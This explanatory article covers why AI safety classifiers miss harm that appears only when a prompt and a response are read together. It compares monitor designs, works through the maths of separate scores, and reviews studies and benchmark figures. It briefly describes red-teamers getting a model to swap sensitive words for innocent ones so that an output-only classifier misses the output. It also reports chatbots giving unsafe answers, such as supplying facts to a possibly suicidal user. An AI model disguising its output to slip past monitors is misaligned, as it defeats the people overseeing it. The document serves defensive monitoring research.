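# Monitoring harm that exists only in the pairing of prompt and response

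## What is harm that exists only in the pairing?

Pair-dependent harm is harm that a reader can see only by taking a prompt and response together, because each is innocuous alone. Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks an AI chat system whether he can have ibuprofen for a sore back, and the model answers, "Yes, that's fine." The question is sensible, and the answer would suit many other questions, but together they amount to dangerous advice because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Many companies that run chat systems use a safety classifier, a separate program that scores text for harmful content. These classifiers often score the prompt and the response separately, so they can miss this kind of harm.

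Medicine has many such cases. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for medical chatbots, includes harmful drug combinations in its list of risks. The label depends on both the response and its context, such as the user's question, the patient's history and other medicines. The same recommendation can therefore be labelled safe for one patient and unsafe for another. If the context does not support a safe label, the label is unsafe. Under that rule, "Yes, that's fine" without the question would be labelled unsafe. This rule may suit a clinic, but it would be impractical for a general chat product because it would flag almost every short reply.

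### Assent, reference and circumstance

The simplest way for a reply to cause pair-dependent harm is to agree with the prompt. Suppose a camper writes that the tent gets cold at night and asks whether the charcoal grill can come inside after dinner, and the model replies, "Sure, good idea." Burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, which can kill people in a closed tent, but the reply mentions neither charcoal nor tents because its content comes entirely from the prompt. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) used the broader term "context-sensitive unsafety" for replies that seem safe alone but are unsafe in context, such as "I think so" in response to a racist generalisation. A classifier that scored only prompts could still catch that example because the prompt is offensive by itself, but it could not catch the tent example, where the prompt is harmless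 by itself.

Sometimes the prompt determines what the words in the reply refer to. A parent explains that there are two blue bottles on the garage shelf, first a sports drink and then windscreen washer fluid, and asks which one the children can have with lunch. "The second one," the model answers. That reply looks harmless without the parent's message. A single ambiguous word can have the same effect. *BingoGuard* (2025), which covers grading the severity of harmful replies, gives the example of a reply about consuming "coke", which might mean the drug or the soft drink. People can also exploit this dependence on the prompt deliberately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes testers who got a model to replace sensitive words with innocent ones, so that its output looked harmless to a classifier that received only the output.

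Other prompts reveal something about the user that makes ordinary information dangerous. For example, a user mentions a severe peanut allergy and asks for a quick noodle sauce, and the model gives a recipe that starts with two spoonfuls of peanut butter. The recipe would be fine in a cookbook. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) collects requests of this type, where the answer is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group, such as pregnant women or people with diabetes or heart disease.

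*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious example from a test of whether chatbots could stand in for therapists. One test message mentioned a personal setback and then asked a plain factual question. Together, these suggested a risk of suicide, and the right response was to attend to the person and leave the facts out. GPT-4o and two of the five commercial therapy bots in the study supplied the facts, in some cases straight after a sentence of sympathy. Across all the symptoms in the experiment, the general-purpose models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. Those models are long out of date, so the rates don't indicate how current ones would perform. The example still matters for monitoring because a classifier that received only the list of facts would have had no grounds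 to flag it.

### The reverse case: an alarming prompt and a safe reply

Scoring the prompt and response separately can also flag harmless exchanges. A classifier that relies on alarming words might block a programmer's question about how to "kill" a frozen process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses this example and reports that, in tests, its own classifier still wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts containing harmful-sounding words. In other cases, the prompt does ask for something harmful but the model responds safely. For example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the model declines and offers help with the user's own network. A system that blocks on the prompt alone would stop the user from seeing that reply, even though the exchange was harmless.

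Let *h* be 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, *p* the prompt and *r* the response. Harm is pair-dependent when *h*(*p*) = 0 and *h*(*r*) = 0 but *h*(*p*, *r*) = 1. In the reverse case, *h*(*p*) = 1, or a classifier labels the prompt harmful, but *h*(*p*, *r*) = 0.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *BeaverTails* that moderation that scores each utterance for toxicity throws out many prompts that a good answer would have made safe, so they had annotators label each question and answer as one unit. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between prompt and response labels in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, which produced 41,944 prompt-response pairs, and had another language model judge whether each response went along with a malicious intent. Two human annotators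 checked 1,050 of the pairs and agreed with the judge on 95% and 93% of them. About 53% of the prompts had a malicious label, but only 8.5% of prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. Prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, and most of the disagreement came from malicious-labelled prompts that got safe responses.

That figure deserves somewhat less weight for two reasons. For some of the prompts, "malicious" meant prompt injection (text meant to hijack a model's instructions), which need not ask for anything harmful, so the two labels partly measure different things. The collection is also about half malicious by design, far more than any ordinary stream of chats. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the prompt is a poor guide to what the model writes.

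Replies have the same problem. OpenAI warns developers that its moderation service can flag a refusal if it discusses harmful content. Giving a classifier both texts doesn't fully solve this, because a harmful prompt can make it misjudge a safe reply. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set in Southeast Asian languages, covers all four combinations of safe and harmful prompts and replies. It tests guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts, responses or conversations as safe or unsafe. When the prompt was harmful, the best guard model wrongly flagged 4% of the safe replies with the prompt included and 1% without it. But leaving out the prompt also raised the share of harmful replies it missed from 16% to 26%.

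### Where pair-dependent harm ends

Much harm is visible in a single message, such as a threat, a slur, or a full set of dangerous instructions. Pair-dependent harm differs from it in wording more than in seriousness. If the model in the opening example had written "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with warfarin," anyone who knew the two drugs would have spotted the mistake from the reply alone, but the danger to the patient would have been the same. A classifier that scores single messages can therefore detect harm more easily when a model habitually restates the question in its answer than when it answers in three words.

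A reader can see cross-turn harm, by contrast, only by reading several exchanges together. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge model scored the health advice on a seven-point safety scale, first with the last five turns as context and then with an added profile of the user based on their earlier conversations. In one Indian case, the model recommended heavy exercises to tone the muscles. The advice first scored 6, with a minor risk of injury from bad form. The score fell to 1 when the judge was given the profile, which showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine.

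Among the 5,657 conversations with such a profile, about one in four that had looked low-risk became high-risk. The first-pass judge already had the user's question, so a classifier that paired each response with its prompt would have missed these cases too. If the user had mentioned the operation in the same message, the prompt and response together would have been enough to identify the risk.

Users seldom put everything relevant into one message. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a judge model rate identical health and finance advice with and without a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the typical score dropped from 5 out of 7 without the description to 3 with it. Adding up to five personal details to the prompts at best narrowed the gap. Both studies used language models as judges and measured estimated risk rather than actual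 harm, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. But they agree on the direction, and they suggest that harm arising from a user's circumstances will often depend partly on information outside the exchange.

### From score to action

A safety classifier takes in text and returns a number. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as violence or self-harm, and an overall true-or-false flag. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts, and an action, such as hiding the content, sending it to a human reviewer or looking into the account. A reply that scores 0.6 triggers the action if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. Developers often choose a threshold based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set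 their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots.

How good a classifier is depends on which mistakes one counts. Take 10,000 invented exchanges, 100 of them harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful, 80 out of 278, or 29%, so roughly seven alarms in ten are false. Precision is low because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a 2% false positive rate produces more false alarms than true ones. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless cases, the same recall and false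 positive rate would give a precision of 98%. For this reason, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend looking at precision whenever the target is rare. A test set that is half harmful can make a monitor look far better than it will on real traffic.

All three figures change when the threshold moves. Two other measures, AUC and AUPRC, summarize performance across all possible thresholds. AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUPRC is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Its chance level is the share of harmful cases in the data (0.01 for the table above), so an AUPRC means little without that share.

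In Mishra and colleagues' test set, 3.56% of pairs were harmful, so random guessing would score about 0.036. WildGuard, a guard model, scored 0.041 from the prompt alone, barely above chance, and 0.615 from the prompt and response together. Part of that increase came from WildGuard not having been trained on their definition of harm. After training on their labels, it scored 0.379 from the prompt alone and 0.685 from both texts. This smaller gap is a fairer measure of what the response adds.

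### Three monitoring designs

A per-message monitor scores each prompt or response on its own. The first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) worked this way, with one classifier for inputs only and another for outputs only.

A pairwise monitor scores a response together with the prompt it answers. Anthropic's version, the exchange classifier, also takes in the earlier conversation. A monitor can be pairwise even if its name suggests otherwise. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reproduces guard-model templates whose "output" check is pairwise because it includes the user's message as well as the reply, though it asks for a verdict on the reply only.

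A whole-conversation monitor scores the conversation so far, or a state or summary carried forward from it. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), for example, a language model receives the full text of a conversation in a single call and returns one label for the user's intent and one for the content.

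## Why do separate scores miss it?

A per-message monitor scores the prompt and the response separately, then uses a rule to combine the scores into a single decision. Whether a rule can detect pair-dependent harm depends on which combinations of prompt and response are harmful. A well-chosen rule works for some patterns, but no sensible rule works for others, however accurate the two classifiers are.

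### Two questions about insulin

People with type 1 diabetes depend on injected insulin. *COVID-19 and Diabetes* advises them never to stop taking it, because of the high risk of complications after an infection, including ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Suppose one patient asks a chat system, "Is it safe to stop my insulin?" and another asks, "Is it safe to keep taking my insulin?" The system answers each with one word.

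| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it safe to stop my insulin?" | harmful | safe |
| "Is it safe to keep taking my insulin?" | safe | harmful |

Both questions are sensible, and "yes" and "no" are each harmless on their own, but two of the four question-answer pairs could put the patient in hospital.

Now suppose a monitor gives each question a score *a* and each answer a score *b*, adds them, and flags the exchange if the total is above a threshold *t*. To get all four exchanges right, it needs

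- *a*(stop) + *b*(yes) > *t* and *a*(keep) + *b*(no) > *t* for the harmful ones;
- *a*(stop) + *b*(no) ≤ *t* and *a*(keep) + *b*(yes) ≤ *t* for the safe ones.

Adding the two harmful inequalities gives *a*(stop) + *a*(keep) + *b*(yes) + *b*(no) > 2*t*. Adding the two safe ones shows that the same sum is at most 2*t*. These contradict each other.

So no choice of scores and threshold works. Weighting one score more than the other doesn't help either, because the weight becomes part of the score.

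Other ways of combining the two scores, such as taking the larger, multiplying them, or requiring both to be high, have the same problem. Under all of these rules, raising a score can never turn a flag into a pass. If the question about stopping insulin scores at least as high as the question about keeping it, a rule that flags "no" to the keeping question must also flag "no" to the stopping question, which is good advice. If the keeping question scores higher, a rule that flags "yes" to the stopping question must also flag "yes" to the keeping question, which is good advice too.

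The only remaining rule flags an exchange when both scores are high or both are low. It would sort these four exchanges correctly, but only because the scores would no longer measure danger and would instead indicate which question the patient asked. On ordinary traffic, where most prompts and responses get low scores, the rule would flag nearly everything.

Logicians call the insulin pattern "exclusive or". Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, studied the same limit in classifiers that take an image and text. If the prompt and response each have one yes-or-no feature, there are 16 possible patterns, and a sum of two separate scores can reproduce 14 of them. The two exceptions are the insulin pattern and the same pattern with "harmful" and "safe" swapped.

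The failure rate rises quickly from two in 16 as features are added. Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random patterns with three features on each side, and sums fitted none of them perfectly. They also built an artificial task in which the right label depended entirely on how the two inputs related to each other. A model that could only add separate scores got 52.8% right, compared with 50% for guessing, while two models that could combine the inputs freely got at least 99%. Random patterns are a poor stand-in for conversation, so these results show what sums can't do in principle, but not how often that matters in practice.

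### When only one combination is harmful

Many pair-dependent cases are easier than the insulin one. Suppose one camper asks to bring a charcoal grill into the tent, another asks to bring in the sleeping bags, and the model answers each with "Sure" or "No". Of the four combinations, only "Sure" to the grill question is dangerous. If the grill question and "Sure" each score 1, and the sleeping-bag question and "No" each score 0, only the dangerous pair adds up to 2.

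| Exchange | Total | Flag if total is above 1.5 | Flag if either score is 1 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Grill, "Sure" (harmful) | 2 | yes | yes |
| Grill, "No" | 1 | no | yes |
| Sleeping bags, "Sure" | 1 | no | yes |
| Sleeping bags, "No" | 0 | no | no |

Adding separate scores works only if the prompt score measures how bad it would be to agree with the prompt and the response score measures how much the reply agrees with it. A classifier trained on ordinary single-message labels would learn neither, since the grill question and "Sure" are both harmless by those labels. It would score both near 0, so their sum would also be near 0.

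The usual rule, shown in the last column of the table, blocks the exchange if either score is too high, rather than adding the two. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a current product that does this. The system checks the user's input first and, if the check fails, returns a preset message instead of the model's answer. If the input passes, the system checks the response, which it can also block or partly mask.

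Under an either-score rule, a developer who wants to catch the dangerous exchange has to flag the grill question or flag "Sure". Flagging the question also blocks "No, the fumes could kill you in there," which is the answer the camper needs. Flagging "Sure" also blocks the harmless reply about sleeping bags and every other "Sure" the model writes.

Blocking on the prompt alone would also block many harmless responses, as data from Mishra and colleagues show. In their data, 509 prompts (8.5%) drew at least one harmful response, but only 18 of these drew one from all seven models, and 159 drew one from exactly one model. A prompt-only monitor with perfect foresight that flagged exactly those 509 prompts would block about 3,560 responses to stop 1,535 harmful ones, a precision of 43%. Four of the five classifiers that the researchers retrained reached slightly higher precision from the prompt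 alone, 46% to 49%, but only by missing at least a third of the harmful responses.

That 43% ceiling comes from pooling seven models. A company that runs only one model could do better, because its monitor could learn which prompts that model handles badly. The monitor would have to relearn them whenever the model changed.

### The best score a reply can get on its own

A response-only monitor has a limit that one can calculate exactly. It gives identical replies identical scores, whatever the users asked. The most accurate score for a reply *r* is therefore the average harm over all the prompts that get that reply:

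*s*(*r*) = Σ *P*(*p* | *r*) × *h*(*p*, *r*)

The sum runs over all prompts *p*. *P*(*p* | *r*) is the share of *r*'s uses that answer prompt *p*. As before, *h*(*p*, *r*) is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose a model writes "Yes, that's fine" 100,000 times, and 10 of those exchanges are harmful. If harmful exchanges count as 1 and the rest as 0, the average is 10/100,000, or 0.0001. This is also the best score for a monitor that must give every exchange the same score *s* and is penalised by the squared distance between *s* and the true value. The total penalty is 10(1 − *s*)² + 99,990*s*², which is smallest at *s* = 0.0001.

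A threshold flags all 100,000 exchanges if it is below 0.0001 and none if it is above, so catching the 10 harmful ones produces 99,990 false alarms, a precision of 0.01%. A larger classifier or more training data wouldn't help, because nothing in the three words distinguishes the harmful uses from the rest.

In the insulin example, suppose patients ask the two questions equally often and each question gets "yes" half the time. The average harm is then 0.5 for both questions and both answers. All four exchanges get the same pair of scores, so the monitor ranks them no better than chance.

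A reply escapes this limit when it repeats the circumstance that makes it dangerous. "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with warfarin" restates the question, so its average harm is close to 1. A long reply that leaves out the circumstance doesn't escape the limit. The noodle recipe with peanut butter runs to several sentences, and almost everyone who gets it can eat it safely. If one in 200 of those users had mentioned a peanut allergy, the best score for the recipe would be 0.005.

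A response-only monitor tends to give lower scores to disguised replies, which use innocent words in place of sensitive ones, because they look like the many replies that really are innocent. This was one reason Cunningham and colleagues adopted the exchange classifier. They also point out that many disguises are recognisable without the prompt, so a response-only monitor can still catch some of them.

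The same formula applies to a prompt-only monitor, except that it averages over responses. If seven equally used models receive a prompt and only one gives a harmful reply, the best possible score for that prompt is one-seventh, or about 0.14. Any threshold low enough to flag the prompt blocks six safe replies for each harmful one.

### From one exchange to a whole conversation

A pairwise monitor avoids these problems within an exchange but has them again between exchanges. Suppose a user says she has just started warfarin and asks which foods to be careful with, and the model gives a good answer. Several exchanges later she asks what helps with a sore back, and the model suggests ibuprofen. A monitor that reads only the last exchange has to score it by its average harm over all the conversations in which it might occur, and in most of those the user doesn't take warfarin.

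Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a different team from the one that compared the seven models, put this into a formal definition. They treat a conversation *S* as a series of turns *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, where each turn is a prompt with its response, so a "turn" here is a whole exchange. A score *g* depends on one turn alone and has the threshold *τ*. A score *G* depends on the turn and everything before it, and has the threshold *θ*. Harm has accumulated across the conversation if three conditions hold:

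- *y*(*S*) = 1, meaning that the conversation as a whole is harmful;
- max *g*(*t*ᵢ) < *τ*, meaning that every turn scores below its threshold;
- max *G*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) ≥ *θ* for some scoring function *G*, meaning that a monitor with the history could detect the harm.

The last condition is meant to ensure that the evidence is somewhere in the conversation. If the user had never mentioned warfarin, no monitor could have found the problem by reading further back. As written, though, the condition rules out nothing, because a function that gave every turn the maximum score would satisfy it. It must also require that *G* stay below *θ* on nearly all harmless conversations.

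The definition also depends on the monitor that supplies *g*. A poor classifier or a high threshold lets more harmful turns pass, so more conversations count as cross-turn harm. A high count may therefore reflect a weak monitor. Defining cross-turn harm by what a careful reader could see in each exchange avoids this problem but requires human judgement.

Adding up the per-turn scores over a conversation makes length count as evidence of harm. Forty harmless turns at 0.05 each add up to 2, while three turns of a harmful conversation at 0.3 each add up to only 0.9. Averaging the scores removes the effect of length but does not solve the insulin problem. If the patient says in one turn whether she means to stop or keep taking her insulin, and gets a "yes" or "no" in the next, the same four inequalities apply to the two turn scores.

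The general argument applies beyond chat. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued that permitted pieces can combine into a forbidden whole, so a filter that checks each piece separately can't guarantee that the whole is acceptable. They also note that this is limited in practice, because the user often has to know already how the pieces fit together.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a version of this result for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. Two agents may each be unable to reach a forbidden capability and yet reach it together, if that capability requires something from both. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. Like the tent case, his example has a single dangerous combination, so a check on the combined capabilities would catch it. The proof is a reason not to approve components one at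 a time and then assume that the assembled system is safe.

Such dependencies seem to be common in agents' work. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public test collections and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. But nearly all software has steps like that, and the figure doesn't measure how often the combinations are dangerous.

### When separate scores are enough

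A monitor can ignore the prompt without losing accuracy if *h*(*p*, *r*) = *h*(*r*), that is, if an exchange is harmful exactly when its response is harmful alone. This is nearly true for most plainly harmful text, such as a threat. Similarly, a monitor can mostly rely on the prompt alone when users state a harmful aim outright, as long as the developer is willing to block some prompts that would have received a safe answer.

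Many of the mistakes that per-message monitors make are not caused by missing context. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that processes each prompt independently, and includes an analysis of the harmful prompts the model missed. Some were harmful only in light of an earlier conversation that the model never received. Others hid the harm in a long story, used indirect phrases such as "take out more cars", or asked for misinformation as though it were an ordinary writing task. A better classifier could have caught this second group from the prompt alone.

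Hessel and Lee's work on images and text suggests that separate scores might often be enough. They took their best models for seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. They then removed the part of each model's output that depended on the combination of image and text, leaving the closest possible sum of an image score and a text score. Performance hardly changed on six of the seven tasks. On two other tests, balanced so that neither the image nor the question alone would be enough, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% and from 60.3% to 41.0%.

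Prompts and replies may not behave like pictures and captions, and the models in the study may have been too weak to use combinations that people would notice. But the contrast is still a reason to read overall results carefully. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful exchanges, and in 950 of them the harm is visible in a single message. A per-message monitor that classified every message perfectly would have a recall of 95%, but it would miss all 50 exchanges in which the harm depends on the combination of messages. It would therefore give no protection to people like the warfarin patient and the camper.

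## Do people and classifiers judge differently when they see both sides?

People and classifiers both judge differently when they see both sides, although the difference is small for most text. Seeing the preceding message changes people's yes-or-no verdict on about one online comment in twenty. Classifiers improve only a little with that context on ordinary comments, but much more on collections that researchers have filled with context-dependent cases.

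### Comments with and without the one before

The most direct evidence about human judgement comes from comments people write to each other. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. Three people in each group judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. The researchers rounded the average of the three judgements to a yes or a no.

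The two groups gave different labels to 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were toxic only with context and four only without it.

| | Toxic with context | Not toxic with context |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toxic alone | 7 | 4 |
| Not toxic alone | 9 | 230 |

The 5.2% is low mainly because nearly all the comments were harmless with or without context. But if the labels given with context are right, the people who read the comments alone found only 7 of the 16 toxic ones, a recall of 44%. In a larger sample, people labelled 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context, and 1.5% of another 10,000 with it.

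Some of the 13 changes were probably noise, since two groups of three people will sometimes disagree even when they see the same thing. A second group without context would have shown how often this happens, but the experiment didn't include one. The group with context also had to say whether the earlier comment was more or less toxic than the one they were judging. The researchers added this question because workers who saw several earlier comments tended to ignore them all, but it may also have made the group more alert to toxicity.

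A year later, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, repeated the comparison on 10,000 news-site comments from the Civil Comments collection. Ten annotators had already judged each comment alone, and five new annotators judged it together with the preceding comment. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of comments, almost exactly the Wikipedia figure.

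*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) found that when annotators changed their judgment of a comment after seeing its context, they mostly changed it from toxic to harmless. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile until one learns that it answers a question about the title of a film. Some judgments changed in the other direction. Only 37% of annotators objected to a comment calling someone "such a tattle tale" when they saw it alone, but 80% did when they also saw the jibe it answered.

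The Wikipedia and news-site results may differ because of the sites, the annotators or the extra question. Whatever the cause, a monitor that reads only one message can both miss harmful text and flag harmless text, and the balance between these mistakes may vary with the source of the text.

The same two teams tested whether context helped classifiers. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several designs and found no consistent gain. The best result came from Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Its AUC rose from 0.793 to 0.819 when they pasted the earlier comment in front of the one to be scored, but the difference was not statistically significant. The classifiers they trained themselves had few toxic examples to learn from, since only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled with context were toxic, and about 90 of those went into training.

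Xenos and colleagues sorted their comments by how much the human score had changed. Adding the earlier comment clearly reduced Perspective's error among comments whose score had changed by at least 0.2, but had no visible effect across the whole collection. An average over ordinary text can therefore hide the benefit of giving a classifier the earlier comment.

The researchers also trained a model to predict which comments people would judge differently in context. The model read only the comment itself, and adding the earlier comment did not help in early tests. The researchers suggest that a reply like "NO!!" already shows that its meaning depends on something else. Of 250 comments the model picked from two million, 39.6% were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 picked at random. So it is sometimes possible to tell from a reply alone that it needs context, even when it is not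 possible to tell whether it is harmful.

### What annotators are told to judge

Annotators who see both the prompt and the response can still miss pair-dependent harm because their instructions tell them to judge each text separately. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces the guard model WildGuard and a test set of 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Three annotators saw both texts of each pair but were told that neither text should affect their verdict on the other.

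Such a rule helps keep annotators from labeling a safe reply as harmful because the prompt is alarming. But an annotator who followed it would have to label "Sure, good idea" as safe, even as an answer to the camper who wants the charcoal grill in the tent. A guard model could score perfectly on this test and still miss that exchange. In BeaverTails, where annotators judged each question and answer as a unit, the same exchange should count as harmful. A guard model's score for "response harm" is therefore hard to interpret without the annotators' instructions.

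It is also unclear how well people can follow such a rule, since they can't forget a prompt they have just read. Rao and colleagues report agreement as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal, 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the response was harmful.

People generally use context when researchers invite them to. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes CASE-Bench, a set of 450 requests, each paired with one context meant to make it safe and one meant to make it unsafe. Twenty-one annotators judged each combination. The context did not significantly shift their labels in three of the 45 categories, including evasion of law enforcement. In a fourth, crimes involving children, they labelled every request unsafe whatever the context. These contexts describe the situation around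 a request, not a model's reply, so the result shows only that circumstances affect people's safety judgements in most categories.

### Replies that pass on their own

In 2021, Sun and colleagues set out to build a dataset, DiaSafety, of only the cases that a reader of single messages would miss. The way they checked the replies is still useful, although the dataset is now mainly of historical interest because the chatbots that wrote some of the replies are many generations old. They removed replies that an automatic filter flagged as toxic, then had annotators read the rest without the prompts. Only replies that passed went on to a second round, where annotators also saw the prompts.

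The researchers defined six kinds of context-sensitive harm:

- offending the user, for example by agreeing when users insult themselves;
- ignoring a risk to the user's mental or physical health;
- giving medical advice without being qualified;
- agreeing with a toxic statement;
- expressing a biased opinion about a social group;
- continuing a sensitive topic by taking sides.

They collected no data for the last one, which they considered too subjective. The other five produced 11,492 pairs, 45% of them unsafe. They then trained classifiers, once with the prompt and once without, to predict whether a pair was safe and, if not, which kind of harm it contained. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high.

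| Label | Reply only | Prompt and reply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Offending the user | 63.0 | 85.2 |
| Ignoring a risk | 59.2 | 77.2 |
| Unqualified medical advice | 90.9 | 94.5 |
| Agreeing with a toxic statement | 80.9 | 94.5 |
| Biased opinion | 48.6 | 66.0 |
| Safe | 81.2 | 86.8 |
| Average | 70.6 | 84.0 |

Seeing the prompt helped the classifier with every label. But 70.6 is surprisingly high for a classifier that reads only replies that people had judged harmless. Those replies must have contained clues to their labels, and some of those clues came from the way the researchers built the dataset.

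For medical advice, the researchers assigned labels using a program they had trained to spot phrases that recommend medicines or treatments. A second classifier could learn the same phrases without seeing any questions. Whether the advice is acceptable depends less on the prompt than on who gives it, because the same advice would be acceptable from a doctor. The researchers expected the small gain in this category for much the same reason.

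DiaSafety's examples of agreement with toxic statements have a similar weakness. The researchers again used a program to find replies that expressed agreement, and they drew many of the prompts from collections of toxic text. In such a dataset, "I agree" nearly always endorses something toxic, so a reply-only classifier does best by scoring it close to 1. In ordinary chat, where people and models agree about films and recipes, the best score would be close to 0. A reply-only classifier that did well on DiaSafety would therefore raise many false alarms in a real product.

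The task also rewarded classifiers for naming the kind of harm, which is often clear from the topic of the reply. For these reasons, the 13.4-point gap between the averages probably understates how much seeing the prompt would help classifiers in ordinary use, though this test can't establish the true figure. Some of the clues may also be genuine, since a reply that two out of three annotators pass can still sound slightly off.

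Existing tools did far worse. On the simpler task of labelling pairs safe or unsafe, Perspective scored 40.8 from the replies alone, while random labels scored 50.8. Perspective's flags still carried a little information, since it flagged 6.3% of the unsafe replies and 3.3% of the safe ones. It scored below chance because the measure averages the F1 for safe pairs with the F1 for unsafe pairs, and flagging so few replies gave it a very low F1 on the unsafe pairs. The low score was also partly a result of how the data was selected, since the researchers had already removed the replies that a similar tool classified as toxic.

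When Sun and colleagues gave Perspective the prompt as well as the reply, its score rose to 58.3. It caught 62.3% of the unsafe pairs but also flagged 45.1% of the safe ones. They attributed the improvement to toxic prompts. If so, Perspective was mostly detecting offensive prompts rather than harmful combinations of prompt and reply. Their own classifier, trained on prompt-reply pairs, scored 85.7 on the same task.

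### People who see both sides still disagree

The DiaSafety labels were uncertain. In the three categories that people labelled by hand, annotator agreement (kappa) was 0.50 for offending the user, 0.36 for biased opinion and 0.24 for ignoring a risk. If half the pairs are unsafe, a kappa of 0.24 means that two annotators give the same label 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. The majority label from three such annotators is unreliable, so some of a classifier's apparent mistakes on ignoring a risk will be errors in the labels.

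That result is awkward for monitoring because ignoring a risk to the user, as when a chatbot supplies facts to someone who may be suicidal, is among the most serious of the six harms. Showing people the prompt gives them the evidence they need, but it also requires them to judge what the user meant and what a good answer would have been.

Later work with longer context has found similar disagreement. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a test of safety warnings for chatbot users, the researchers and an independent person labelled the same 100 conversations. They agreed 71% of the time on whether a conversation had a safety issue and 45% of the time on the exact categories. The best language-model prompt did slightly better, with 75% and 51%.

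The choice of judge may even matter more than how much of the conversation the judge sees. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used language models to label what users expressed to AI companions and how the companions responded. Switching to a different model changed 3 to 5 times more labels than extending the context from 4 turns to 16. The 4-turn version already included the message being answered, so this result is not evidence against showing a judge both sides. It suggests that a team comparing two monitors should use the same judge for both.

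### What the response adds

DiaSafety compares replies alone with complete pairs. Mishra and colleagues compared prompts alone with complete pairs in their test of seven open-weight models. Their prompt and response labels agreed only about as often as expected by chance. They also trained five classifiers on complete pairs, then tested each one with and without the response. The score of Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, changed the most. Its AUPRC was 0.885 with the response and 0.052 without it, barely above the chance level of 0.036.

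This large drop exaggerates what the response contributes. Every example in Llama Guard's training included a response, and without one it flagged far too much. At the threshold chosen for prompts alone, only 7% of its flags were correct. The other four classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone, and adding the response raised their scores by 0.19 to 0.31. The fairest comparison would have been with a classifier trained on prompts alone. The researchers didn't train one, and they acknowledge that it might do better.

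Nor did they test any classifier on responses alone. Llama Guard's 0.885 therefore shows that a monitor should read the response, but not that it needs to read the prompt as well. Put side by side, the main comparisons leave one column empty in every row:

| Classifier and measure | Prompt alone | Reply alone | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perspective on Wikipedia comments, AUC | not tested | 0.793 | 0.819 |
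| Perspective on DiaSafety, F1 | not tested | 40.8 | 58.3 |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier, F1 | not tested | 70.6 | 84.0 |
| Llama Guard, AUPRC | 0.052 | not tested | 0.885 |
| Mishra and colleagues' other four, AUPRC | 0.38–0.51 | not tested | 0.65–0.71 |

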